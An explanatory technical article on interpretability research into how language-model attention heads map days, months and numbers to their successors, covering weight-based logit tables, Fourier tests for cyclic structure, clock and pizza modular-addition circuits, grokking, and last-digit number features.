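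Subtracting each output day's average logit over the seven inputs, a correction for constant preferences, would hide this failure. Monday's average is −3 and Sunday's is about 0.4. After the subtraction, Monday has a score of 2 in the Sunday column and Sunday has a score of −0.4, so the head appears to get all seven days right. The uncorrected table is the one that matters for the step from Sunday to Monday, because the running model doesn't remove Monday's general disadvantage as the correction does.

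A bias of this kind treats the week as a line with two ends. The answer for Sunday can still be correct if the push towards the next day is stronger than the push away from earlier days. Head 9.1 ranks Monday first when the day in the prompt is Sunday, so any such bias must be too weak to change that result.

### Anthropic's tables and their components

Ameisen and Batson replicated the work on successor heads in September 2024 and presented their results as preliminary. Their method differs from the effective OV circuit in several ways. They ran whole sequences through the model and recorded the residual stream after the first MLP, so their vectors include the embedding and whatever the first attention layer added. From there they used only the weights. They also included Roman numerals and put every ordered token into a single table.

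Ameisen and Batson's single table is a stricter test than a table of days, because for a head to get "Monday" right, "Tuesday" must score higher than every number, letter and month as well as the other six days. If a head turned "Wednesday" into "June", this would count as an error in the single table, but a table of days wouldn't include "June". The best head gave its top score to the successor for about 80% of the tokens, and the second-best for about 60%. Because the test is stricter, these figures aren't directly comparable with Gould and colleagues' scores.

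The second head confuses numbers with other numbers, whether written as numerals or words, and calendar words with other calendar words. The best head's table has related blocks. For "1", "2" scores highest, but "two", "second", "February", "3" and "4" also score highly. Such links between sequences may also explain why Lan and colleagues found ordinal words among head 9.1's top outputs for "August".

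To find out whether the same patterns recur in other heads, Ameisen and Batson used independent component analysis. This statistical method describes many mixed signals as weighted sums of a smaller number of sources. They wrote each head's table as one long row of numbers and stacked the rows of all heads. The method then looked for a set of component tables from which it could rebuild every row:

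table of a head ≈ a₁ × component 1 + a₂ × component 2 + …

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on differ from head to head. Ameisen and Batson chose this method because they expected most heads to use only a few components strongly, and the strength of one component to be largely unrelated to that of another.

One component resembles succession but mixes related sequences, so "1" leads to "2", "two" and "second". Another resembles copying, with "Monday" leading to "Monday" and "Mon". Several others respond to the type of sequence but not to the position within it. In one of these, any English number word or numeral raises the logits of all small numbers almost equally, while each Roman numeral lowers the logits of all Roman numerals.

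A head can combine two such imprecise components into a precise answer. Suppose that for the input "two", the succession component adds 2 to the logits of "3", "three" and "third", and a category component adds 1 to the logit of every cardinal number word. Only "three" gets both, for a total of 3. Neither component alone contains the rule that "three" follows "two", since the succession component ignores the type of sequence and the category component ignores the position in it.

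The heads with the highest successor scores also had the largest weights on the succession component. Both measures come from the same tables, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures. Ablation gave more independent support. The three highest-scoring heads ranked first, third and fifth by their effect on the right answer.

If days share a succession component with numbers, that is evidence against the idea that the head stores a separate list for each sequence. But a shared component also fits a cycle poorly. Second place is followed by third in every sequence, while seventh place is followed by eighth among the ordinals and by first among the days. A component that doesn't distinguish between sequences would push "Sunday" towards items in eighth place, so the table needs something specific to the week to return to Monday.

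### What each kind of table can reveal

A weight table takes little compute, since one set of matrix products covers every token in the vocabulary, including words that nobody would think to put in a prompt. Elhelo and Geva used such tables to look for functions they had not defined in advance. For each head, they selected the tokens whose vectors its OV matrix lengthens by the largest factor, listed the top outputs for those tokens, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, they found heads that map days to months or months to years. Human judges checked GPT-4o's answers and found that it was right in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern.

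A weight table doesn't show where the head attends, so the table for head 9.1 would be the same even if the head never attended to a day.

The other main problem is that the table gives late heads an early representation. Head 9.1 reads a stream that nine layers have changed, but the effective OV circuit supplies only the output of the first MLP. Ameisen and Batson found that the tables were sensible even for heads in late layers. Elhelo and Geva tested the problem more directly by running prompts such as "This is a document about England" through Llama-3.1 8B. They restricted each head's attention to the last word, so that it read only the real stream at that word, and compared the head's outputs with the score from its weights. For most relations, the correlation across heads was between 0.71 and 0.95.

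The agreement was sometimes weaker when the heads could also attend to the other words. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Elhelo and Geva also report some larger drops in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. A weight table is thus a reasonable first guess at what a head does in a sentence, but it can be wrong for particular relations.

Comparing the weight table with a table recorded from prompts can help locate where the model steps from one day to the next. Suppose an earlier layer has written "Tuesday" into the stream at the position of " Monday". A copying head that reads from that position will produce "Tuesday", so the prompt table will make it look like a successor head. Its weight table will show copying, because the calculation leaves out what the earlier layer added. If both tables show succession, the head itself probably maps each day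 to the next. If only the weight table shows succession, the head may be attending to other positions, or later additions to the stream may have changed what it reads.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows why attention alone is not a substitute for the weight table. Xu tested three models with about 1 billion active parameters on 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. The models predicted the next item correctly 76% to 81% of the time. Xu selected candidate successor heads by how strongly they attend to the current token, not by what their weights do to it.

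The selected heads differed between models. In Pythia-1B, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one. In OLMo-1B, all five candidates were in layer 0. Removing them lowered accuracy from 80.5% to zero, but removing five random heads from the same layer also lowered it by 57.5 percentage points on average. In OLMoE, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, removing the five candidates lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, while removing a set of heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 58.

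These results don't contradict Gould and colleagues, because the successor score doesn't use attention. The effective OV circuit also can't show what the heads in layer 0 of OLMo-1B do, because they run before the first MLP and don't receive its output. The plain product W_U W_OV W_E is the appropriate table for these heads.

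## Telling modular arithmetic from a memorised order

One way to test whether a component treats the week as a cycle is to start at Monday in its logit table and repeatedly move to the current day's top-scoring day. If the component handles the whole week, the path visits all seven days and returns to Monday on the seventh step. The invented table from earlier fails this test even after the correction for constant preferences, because the path reaches Sunday after six steps and stays there.

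Returning to the starting day after seven steps doesn't by itself show that a head cycles through the week, because a head that copies Monday to Monday is also back at Monday after seven steps. Copying every day is the only exception. If seven steps return every day to itself, the days form loops whose lengths divide 7, and since 7 is prime, there is either one loop of seven or seven loops of one. Months allow more exceptions because 12 isn't prime. For example, a table that swaps January and February and copies the other ten months also returns every month to itself after twelve steps.

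The loop must also follow calendar order, because moving two days at a time (Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday) still makes a single loop of seven. Head 9.1 of GPT-2 small meets every criterion, since it ranked the right day first on all seven prompts.

A model that has only memorised a list of seven pairs would also pass. We can't tell from the top-scoring day for each input whether the model has memorised a list or learned something more regular. But those days account for only seven of the 49 logits, and the other 42 may help distinguish the two.

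### Tables that depend only on distance

If a component does the same thing to every day, the score for Tuesday after Monday should equal the score for Wednesday after Tuesday, and likewise for every other distance:

T(i, j) = g(j − i mod 7)

where i is the input day and j the output day. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Each row is the row above it moved one cell to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, so seven numbers determine all 49.

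Real tables are only approximately circulant. A table's circulant share measures how closely it fits, and is the fraction of its sum of squares that remains after each cell is replaced with the average of the seven cells at the same distance. If each output day's average is subtracted first, a table of random numbers keeps one seventh (14%) on average. The corrected invented table keeps 82%, and the weak score for Monday after Sunday accounts for over a third of the missing 18%.

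The discrete Fourier transform describes a circulant table in terms of waves. The wave with frequency k completes k turns over the seven days. Its value on day j is ω^(kj), where ω is the complex number cos(2π/7) + √−1 · sin(2π/7), and multiplying by ω means turning by a seventh of a circle. If we multiply each entry in row i by the wave's value on that output day and add up the results, we get, with d = j − i,

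Σ_j T(i, j) ω^(kj) = Σ_d g(d) ω^(k(i + d)) = ω^(ki) · G(k), where G(k) = Σ_d g(d) ω^(kd)

The same wave comes out, multiplied by the number G(k). The transform therefore diagonalises the table, meaning that no frequency mixes with any other. The magnitude of G(k) is the strength of that frequency, and its angle gives how far the table shifts the wave. Frequency 0 is the constant part. Because logits are real numbers, frequencies 4, 5 and 6 mirror 3, 2 and 1, so the week has three distinct nonzero frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine.

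### A lookup and a rotation, worked out

A pure lookup gives 1 to the next day and 0 to the others, so only g(1) is nonzero and G(k) = ω^k, which has magnitude 1 at every frequency. Subtracting each output day's average of 1/7 removes the constant part and leaves the three distinct nonzero frequencies equally strong.

A rotation places the seven days at equal angles around a circle, turns the input day by one seventh of a circle, and scores each day by its closeness to the result:

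T(i, j) = cos(2π(j − i − 1)/7)

All the strength is now at frequency 1 and its mirror image, where G has length 3.5, and the other frequencies have none. The table has rank 2 because the cosine splits into two products, each of a number for the input day and a number for the output day:

cos(2π(i + 1)/7) · cos(2πj/7) + sin(2π(i + 1)/7) · sin(2πj/7)

The rows for Monday look like this. The third row averages a circle at frequency 1 and a circle at frequency 2.

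| Source of the scores | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One circle | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |
| Two circles | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 | −0.562 | −0.139 | −0.139 | −0.562 |

With the days on one circle, the scores fall from 1 to 0.623, −0.223 and −0.901 as distance from the right answer increases. For the day after Monday, Tuesday scores highest, but only 0.377 above Monday and Wednesday, which tie for second. A lookup does not score days higher for being close to the right answer.

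### Why real tables blur the contrast

The third row is already closer to the lookup than the second. With all three circles at equal strength, the difference disappears. Writing x for j − i − 1,

(2/7) · [cos(2πx/7) + cos(4πx/7) + cos(6πx/7)] = 6/7 when x = 0, and −1/7 otherwise

A component that rotates the days on three circles at once, with equal strength at every frequency, produces the same table as a memorised list with its average subtracted. Equal strengths at all frequencies therefore don't rule out rotation.

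This happens in trained networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition mod 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all eleven possible frequencies with similar strengths. The researchers proved that the outputs of such a network add up to approximately an indicator function, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer.

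A lookup from a list of pairs can also be mistaken for a rotation. Suppose that neighbouring days have similar vectors, so the days on either side of the right answer get half its score. The strengths are then 1 + cos(2πk/7), which is 1.62, 0.78 and 0.10 for the three frequencies. Frequency 1 has 81% of the total squared strength, although the component does not rotate anything. The corrected invented table is in between, with 62%, 32% and 6%. Random noise makes a rotation look more like a lookup, because it adds the same expected amount to every frequency. A greater-than bias makes a table less circulant, because it depends on which day begins the week.

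The spectrum also depends on the order in which we number the items. Earlier researchers reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication used "all frequencies", with no clear sparse structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses the same task in a basis built on discrete logarithms. For example, the nonzero numbers mod 7 can be ordered 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, where each is three times the one before, mod 7. Multiplying by 3 is then a single step forward, so multiplication becomes addition of positions mod 6. A model may therefore be using a regular method even if its spectrum looks flat in the usual order. Days have one obvious order, but a model could still number them differently.

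### Other offsets

Even a perfect one-circle table would show only a rotation by one fixed angle. A fixed matrix can perform that rotation, so it is succession rather than addition, which requires the second number to set the angle.

To test this, a researcher makes one table for each offset n from zero to six, with prompts such as "two days after Monday". If the model adds, all seven tables follow one rule:

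T_n(i, j) = g(j − i − n mod 7)

The 343 logits then reduce to seven numbers, and each extra day in the offset rotates G(k) by k/7 of a full turn. A component that only steps forward by one day fails because its table is the same for every offset.

A component that has memorised all 49 sums with equal confidence also follows this rule. To distinguish it from a component that adds, we need to test sums that were absent from training. We can't easily confirm that a phrase like "three days after Saturday" never appeared in a published language model's training text. Researchers who train their own networks can leave some sums out of the training data.

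### Addition mod 113 in a small transformer

In the standard reference, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers mod 113. The input is "a b =", with one token for each number, and the model predicts the sum at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually got almost all the others right, and memorising the training sums can't explain those answers.

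Nanda and colleagues found that the network works in four steps. It uses five frequencies, w = 2πk/113 with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for each frequency. This puts each number on five circles.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
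3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, this step needs only a matrix.
4. The logit of c is the weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

The wrap-around needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same direction. On a circle of seven days with Monday at 0 degrees, each day is a step of about 51.4 degrees, so Saturday is at 257.1 degrees. Adding three days adds 154.3 degrees and gives 411.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 51.4 degrees, or Tuesday.

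The fourth step makes the answer reliable. Each of the five cosines equals 1 at the right answer, but with only one cosine, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. When all five are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, scores about 2.6.

Several parts of the network provide evidence for this algorithm. The embedding has substantial strength at only six frequencies, including the five above. A sum of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, approximates the matrix from neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along the MLP directions that this matrix uses, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain between 93% and 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

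Periodic patterns could still be a by-product, so the interventions are better evidence. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits increased the loss, which is the average penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. They also replaced all the logits, about 1.4 million, with a weighted sum of five cosines. This sum explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and using it reduced the loss by about 80%. The remaining 5% therefore seems to hurt the model's answers more than it helps them.

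### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), compares two ways of doing the second step in networks trained to add mod 59. The paper calls Nanda and colleagues' method the clock, because the method adds angles the way a clock hand does. The clock method has to multiply values that come from a by values that come from b, which attention can do when its weights depend on the tokens.

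Zhong and colleagues then trained a transformer whose attention was fixed at the same value for every token. It also learned to add, by a method they called the pizza. The network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

This midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. It may be on either side of the centre, so each answer has two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza. The network then has to double the angle while treating the opposite slices alike. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, can compute absolute values easily. The logit of c is roughly

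|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the second is the clock's logit. When the inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and the signal almost disappears.

Suppose a model used this method for days, with day numbers and offsets on the same circle. Two days after Wednesday would be 2 + 2, with a first factor of 1, and two days after Saturday would be 5 + 2, with a first factor of only 0.22. At frequencies 2 and 3, the factor for Saturday would be 0.90 and 0.62, so adding circles at those frequencies would help. Zhong and colleagues observed this in their pizza network, which got 32.8% of the sums right when they kept only one circle in its embeddings and 91.4% when they kept three. The clock network got all of them right with three circles.

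"The Clock and the Pizza" distinguishes the two methods with two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over many sums. The pizza method adds the embeddings first, so small changes to either have the same effect. In the clock method, the effect of changing a depends on b. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs that are equally far apart, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. It is low when the distance determines most of the logit, as in the pizza method.

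| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines the inputs | Multiplication | Averaging, then absolute values |
| Logit of c at one frequency | cos(w(a + b − c)) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The percentages and decimals are for one typical network of each kind. Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the pizza network's logits, keeping one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Since the clock formula fits well even on a network that doesn't use it, a good fit is weak evidence unless researchers also test the alternative formula.

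The pizza algorithm complicates the circulant test for days. If a model used it with one circle to answer "tomorrow" prompts, the Tuesday row would have full strength, but the Friday and Saturday rows would have only 22% of that. The table would be far from circulant even though the model was adding mod 7. Rescaling each row to the same size before averaging corrects for this.

### One family or several algorithms?

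Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of fixed and ordinary attention and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention grew. They concluded that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn qualitatively different algorithms. Two later papers, which have several authors in common, disagree with this conclusion.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency marks a group of answers as plausible, and the right answer is where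 the groups overlap. The groups are approximate because the frequencies needn't divide the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed for the right answer to lead clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found roughly this growth in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. They also found that single-frequency solutions are possible but rare, because the right answer leads by very little when there is only one frequency.

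In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally. In their account, each neuron in the first MLP layer receives the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency form a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps a and b separate. The disc is a projection of the torus. A clock should instead have a circle of summed angles at this point.

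They tested this on Zhong and colleagues' published networks. In both the clock and pizza networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in these inputs, and the points formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks with fixed or ordinary attention also had very similar patterns of neuron activity.

The two types still differ strongly in gradient symmetricity on average, even though neither of the older measures classifies every network correctly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a term that depends on a + b before the MLP acts, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. There is good evidence that these networks share most of their method, but the labels "clock" and "pizza" may still describe how much of the multiplication attention performs.

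The distance factor also has an effect in He and colleagues' analysis of a simplified network that squares each neuron's input. They proved that when a and b differ, the indicator function has extra peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at a + b. For three days after Saturday, or 5 + 3, the main peak would be at Tuesday, with smaller ones at Thursday (10 mod 7 = 3) and Sunday (6). A simple lookup would not be expected to favour those two days, so searching for the extra peaks could detect addition even when all frequencies are equally strong.

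Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others had embeddings along a line or on more complicated curves. So the absence of a circle doesn't show that a network has memorised the sums, even if it only learns to add.

### How training arrives at the solution

Nanda and colleagues' network got its training sums right early on, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training set to reach near-perfect accuracy on held-out sums. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five key frequencies kept in the logits, and the loss on the training sums with only those five removed. A memorised lookup spreads over all frequencies, so removing five of 56 should hardly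 affect it.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and didn't use the key frequencies. From then until pass 9,400, removing those frequencies reduced performance more and more, although accuracy on unseen sums remained low. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part faded and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. Throughout training, weight decay penalised large weights, which favoured the circular method because it needs smaller weights than the memorised list. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, grokking didn't occur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that later researchers explained grokking as a competition between the two solutions and predicted from this that a network can also lose its ability to generalise, which experiments confirmed.

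He and colleagues explain which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. A neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, which grow in parallel. The one that dominates is usually strong from the start, with its phases in the input and output weights already close to alignment. The particular five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network therefore probably resulted from its random starting weights. When He and colleagues left a quarter of the pairs out of training, the network first memorised pairs that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero before it memorised those too.

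*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier explanations assume the Fourier basis from the start. Sines and cosines can represent modular addition, but that doesn't mean training has to find them. The paper instead derives the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data, for a two-layer network trained with some wrong labels. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that the circle usually becomes visible in the last layer's weights before the embeddings settle. Searching only the embeddings could therefore miss a solution that is still forming.

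### What doesn't carry over to a language model

There are only 49 sums to learn for days, so training pushes a language model towards a general method much less than it pushes a network with 12,769 sums to learn. The language model also has other things to learn from the same text, which probably mentions the day after Monday far more often than five days after Thursday. The pressures that produced circles in the small networks may therefore be too weak to produce them here.

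The small modulus also changes what a circular solution would look like. Mod 113, there are 56 frequencies to choose from, so the use of only five stands out. Days have only three, and a model that uses all three equally produces the same table as a lookup. Months are slightly better for this test because they have six frequencies, but only frequencies 1 and 5 give each month its own place on the circle. Frequency 2, for example, puts January and July at the same point.

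Nanda and colleagues could also test their whole network at once, because it has one layer and only does addition. They caution that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. A day table for head 9.1 covers only one of the 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. Even if the table were perfectly circulant, another part of the model could be producing the answers to calendar sums.

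Finally, a language model may add without using a cycle of seven. The "mod 10" features that Gould and colleagues found in successor heads are one hint of this. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B represents days and months as circles, but adds in base ten and then converts the sum to a day or month. Testing only for a period of seven would miss this method, so the search has to include other periods, especially two, five and ten.

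## The number code that successor heads read

A successor head multiplies every token's vector by the same matrices, whether the token is " Monday", " March" or " 12". It could store a separate entry for each word, but a position code shared by all the sequences would need much less room. Gould and colleagues looked for such a code in Pythia-1.4B, where head 12.0 has the highest successor score. They examined the first MLP's output vectors, because the effective OV circuit passes these to the head. They number days and months from one, so Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7.

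### Splitting a token into position and sequence

Their hypothesis is that the vector for "February" is the sum of a part that means "second" and a part that means "month":

v(February) ≈ position(2) + sequence(month)

If this is right, it should be possible to take the position from "Tuesday" and the sequence from "July", add them, and get "February".

To test this, Gould and colleagues trained two matrices, P for position and S for sequence. The two must add up to the identity matrix, so that splitting a vector and adding its parts returns the original. For the pair "Tuesday" and "July", the predicted vector for "February" is

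P v(Tuesday) + S v(July)

Training rewards a predicted vector for being close to the real vector for "February", for decoding to the token "February", and for producing nearly the same logits as the real vector when used as input to head 12.0.

The decoding uses another trained matrix because the unembedding matrix isn't suited to vectors this early in the model. Using the unembedding matrix here tends to give words that often follow the token, such as " morning" after " Sunday". The trained decoder recovered the original token for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens left out of its training.

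On 500 held-out pairs, every prediction decoded to the right token. These pairs can include tokens that appeared in other pairs during training, so Roman numerals, which the training set left out, are a harder test. Gould and colleagues took the position from each numeral from I to XII and the sequence from the first item of each list. Some of the results were:

| Position from | Sequence from "1" | From "first" | From "Monday" | From "January" |
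|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 2 | second | Tuesday | February |
| IV | 4 | fourth | Thursday | April |
| V | 22 | second | Tuesday | February |
| VI | 6 | sixth | Saturday | June |

All the errors came from I, V and X, which are also letters. "V" is the 22nd letter of the alphabet, which explains the 22. There is no 22nd day or month, so the decoder gives the second day or month instead, as a code based on the last digit would. Counting modulo 7 would give Monday (22 mod 7 = 1), and counting modulo 12 would give October (22 mod 12 = 10). The results for "X", the 24th letter, are mixed. Among the ordinals it gives "fourth", which fits the last digit, but among the months it gives December, which fits counting modulo 12, since 24 is a multiple of 12.

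In this test a trained decoder reads the predicted vectors, and the head may read them differently. When Gould and colleagues applied head 12.0 to the predictions and checked for the next item, accuracy fell to 90% on the held-out pairs and to 12.5% with Roman numerals. Combining the position from "VI" with the sequence from "Monday" gives Saturday, so the head should have produced "Sunday", but it produced "VII". With "II" and "Monday", it produced "Third" instead of "Wednesday". Both outputs have the right position but the wrong sequence. P therefore seems to carry over some information about the type of sequence that affects the head's output but not the decoder's. The split describes fairly well how the model stores these tokens, but it poorly predicts the head's output for unfamiliar combinations.

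A shared position code may also be limited to words with a fixed place in a list. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, four sparse autoencoder features ranked among the top twenty for more than one of these tasks, but all four mainly detected the value zero. This suggests that the model has no general code for "third in order". The result doesn't contradict Gould and colleagues, because several of these quantities depend on the surrounding text, whereas March is always the third month.

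### Features for the last digit

To find out what the position part contains, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the outputs of the first MLP. The training tokens were numbers from 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, and far fewer tokens from the other sequences.

To find each number's most important feature, they removed one feature at a time from the autoencoder's reconstruction, applied the head and the unembedding matrix, and recorded the probability of the next number. They chose the feature whose removal lowered this probability most.

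Numbers with the same last digit often have the same most important feature. Within a group such as 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93, on average 58.5% of the numbers shared the same most important feature, while the rest depended more on other features.

Gould and colleagues trained the autoencoder 100 times and averaged the most common choices for each group, which gave ten "mod-10" features, f₀ to f₉. Given f₃ alone, the head assigns high logits to numbers ending in 4. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-2.8B and in a GPT-2 medium model trained by Stanford researchers.

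An autoencoder can introduce patterns of its own, so they also tried two methods that don't use one. For the first, they trained a linear classifier to predict the last digit of the numbers from 0 to 500. The ten directions it learned have an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the matching mod-10 features, while unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to zero. The classifier also gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 tokens of kinds it had never seen, including number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, days and months.

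The other method was to switch off each neuron in the first MLP and measure how well the head still incremented the numbers from 0 to 99. Among the 16 neurons with the largest effect, the most common pattern was a peak in activity every ten numbers. This check is the most independent because it involves no training and uses the model's own neurons.

### Turning "fifth" into "seventh"

If the head reads these features, changing them should change its output in a predictable way. Suppose we want the head to treat "fifth" as "seventh":

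1. Take the vector v that the first MLP produces for "fifth".
2. Measure how much of feature 5 it contains, which is the dot product a = v · f₅.
3. Remove that amount of feature 5 and add the same amount of feature 7, which gives v − a f₅ + a f₇.
4. Apply the head and the unembedding matrix, and compare the logits of the ordinals.

The head should now favour "eighth", and it does.

Gould and colleagues repeated this for many tokens and target digits. It worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29, counting only cases where the target digit is larger than the original. This leaves out almost half of the possible changes. For months, they also had to double the amount of each feature. They chose this setting by checking which amounts changed the position without changing the type of sequence.

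Most of the successes with months were short moves. January could become February or March but no later month. A code that cleanly represented each month's position should allow longer moves too.

Changes to a smaller digit usually failed because of the head's greater-than bias. Replacing feature 5 with feature 3 in "35", for example, pushes the head towards the forties instead of the thirties. The head doesn't show this bias when it reads the mod-10 features alone. The bias must therefore come from information in the vector that the ten features leave out.

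### Why the features don't explain the week

The features didn't steer days at all. When the head read them alone, the logits of the seven days showed no clear pattern of succession. The classifier's mistakes are consistent with this. Five of its eight misses were January, December, Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and the other three were "V", "X" and "XV".

The failure on January and December is understandable, because neither month has a matching feature. January and November are months 1 and 11, so their numbers end in the same digit, as do those of February and December, months 2 and 12. Gould and colleagues found that feature 1 behaves like "November" and feature 2 like "February".

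Even if the classifier had made no mistakes, a code of period ten couldn't produce the step from December to January or from Sunday to Monday. December is month 12, so a head that read only the last digit of the month number would treat it like February and favour March. The code would work for Monday to Saturday, because the day numbers stay below ten, but Sunday is day 7 and there is no day 8. A head that also gets Sunday and December right must be using something besides this code.

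The obvious alternative is a code of period seven. Gould and colleagues trained further classifiers on numbers, one for each modulus from 2 to 25, and applied them to the calendar:

| Classifier trained on numbers | Days right | Months right |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder mod 10 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 12 |
| Remainder mod 7 | 0 of 7 | |
| Remainder mod 12 | | 8 of 12 |

Random guessing would get at least four of the seven days right mod 10 only about 0.3% of the time, so Monday to Thursday probably do have something in common with the numbers 1 to 4. The mod 7 classifier got no days right, but random guessing would also miss all seven about a third of the time. This classifier also had little to learn from, since 7 was among the six moduli with the lowest accuracy on held-out numbers (7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, all prime). Its result therefore shows that numbers don't have a code of period seven that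 days could share, though days might still have one of their own.

The autoencoder results don't rule out a separate set of features for days either. The autoencoder was trained mainly on numbers, and Gould and colleagues studied only the features it found for numbers.

### Base ten in other models

Researchers usually describe the number code in larger models as a set of waves rather than separate features for each digit. In a base-ten Fourier code, the vector for a number n contains sines and cosines of n with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses such waves even in calendar sums.

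The mod-10 features are compatible with a model that stores last digits on circles, because the two descriptions can hold the same information. A feature that is 1 for numbers ending in 3 and 0 for all others equals a constant plus five waves, with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, just as three circles of equal strength can reproduce a lookup for the week. A sparse autoencoder will tend to find one feature per digit, because each number activates only one of those features but has a nonzero value on most of the waves.

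Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, searched for these waves in the embeddings of many models. They treated the embeddings of consecutive numbers as a signal and measured the strength of each frequency. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings that don't use a transformer.

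The peaks also appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in text, so a peak is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about last digits. Suppose a number's code were the sum of its two digits. Then 4, 13 and 22 would all have the code 4, and no method could recover their last digits from it. But the average code would still rise steadily from numbers ending in 0 to those ending in 9, which is enough to produce a peak at period ten. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can recover the remainder only if there is a peak, but that even an arbitrarily large peak doesn't guarantee that it can.

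They confirmed this by training their own models with about 300 million parameters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear classifier scored 85 for the last digit in a transformer. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the peak at period ten was larger but the classifier stayed at chance. They also trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced each number with a random one, drawn according to how common it was. The peaks remained but the last digit was no longer recoverable, so learning it depends on which words and other numbers appear around each number.

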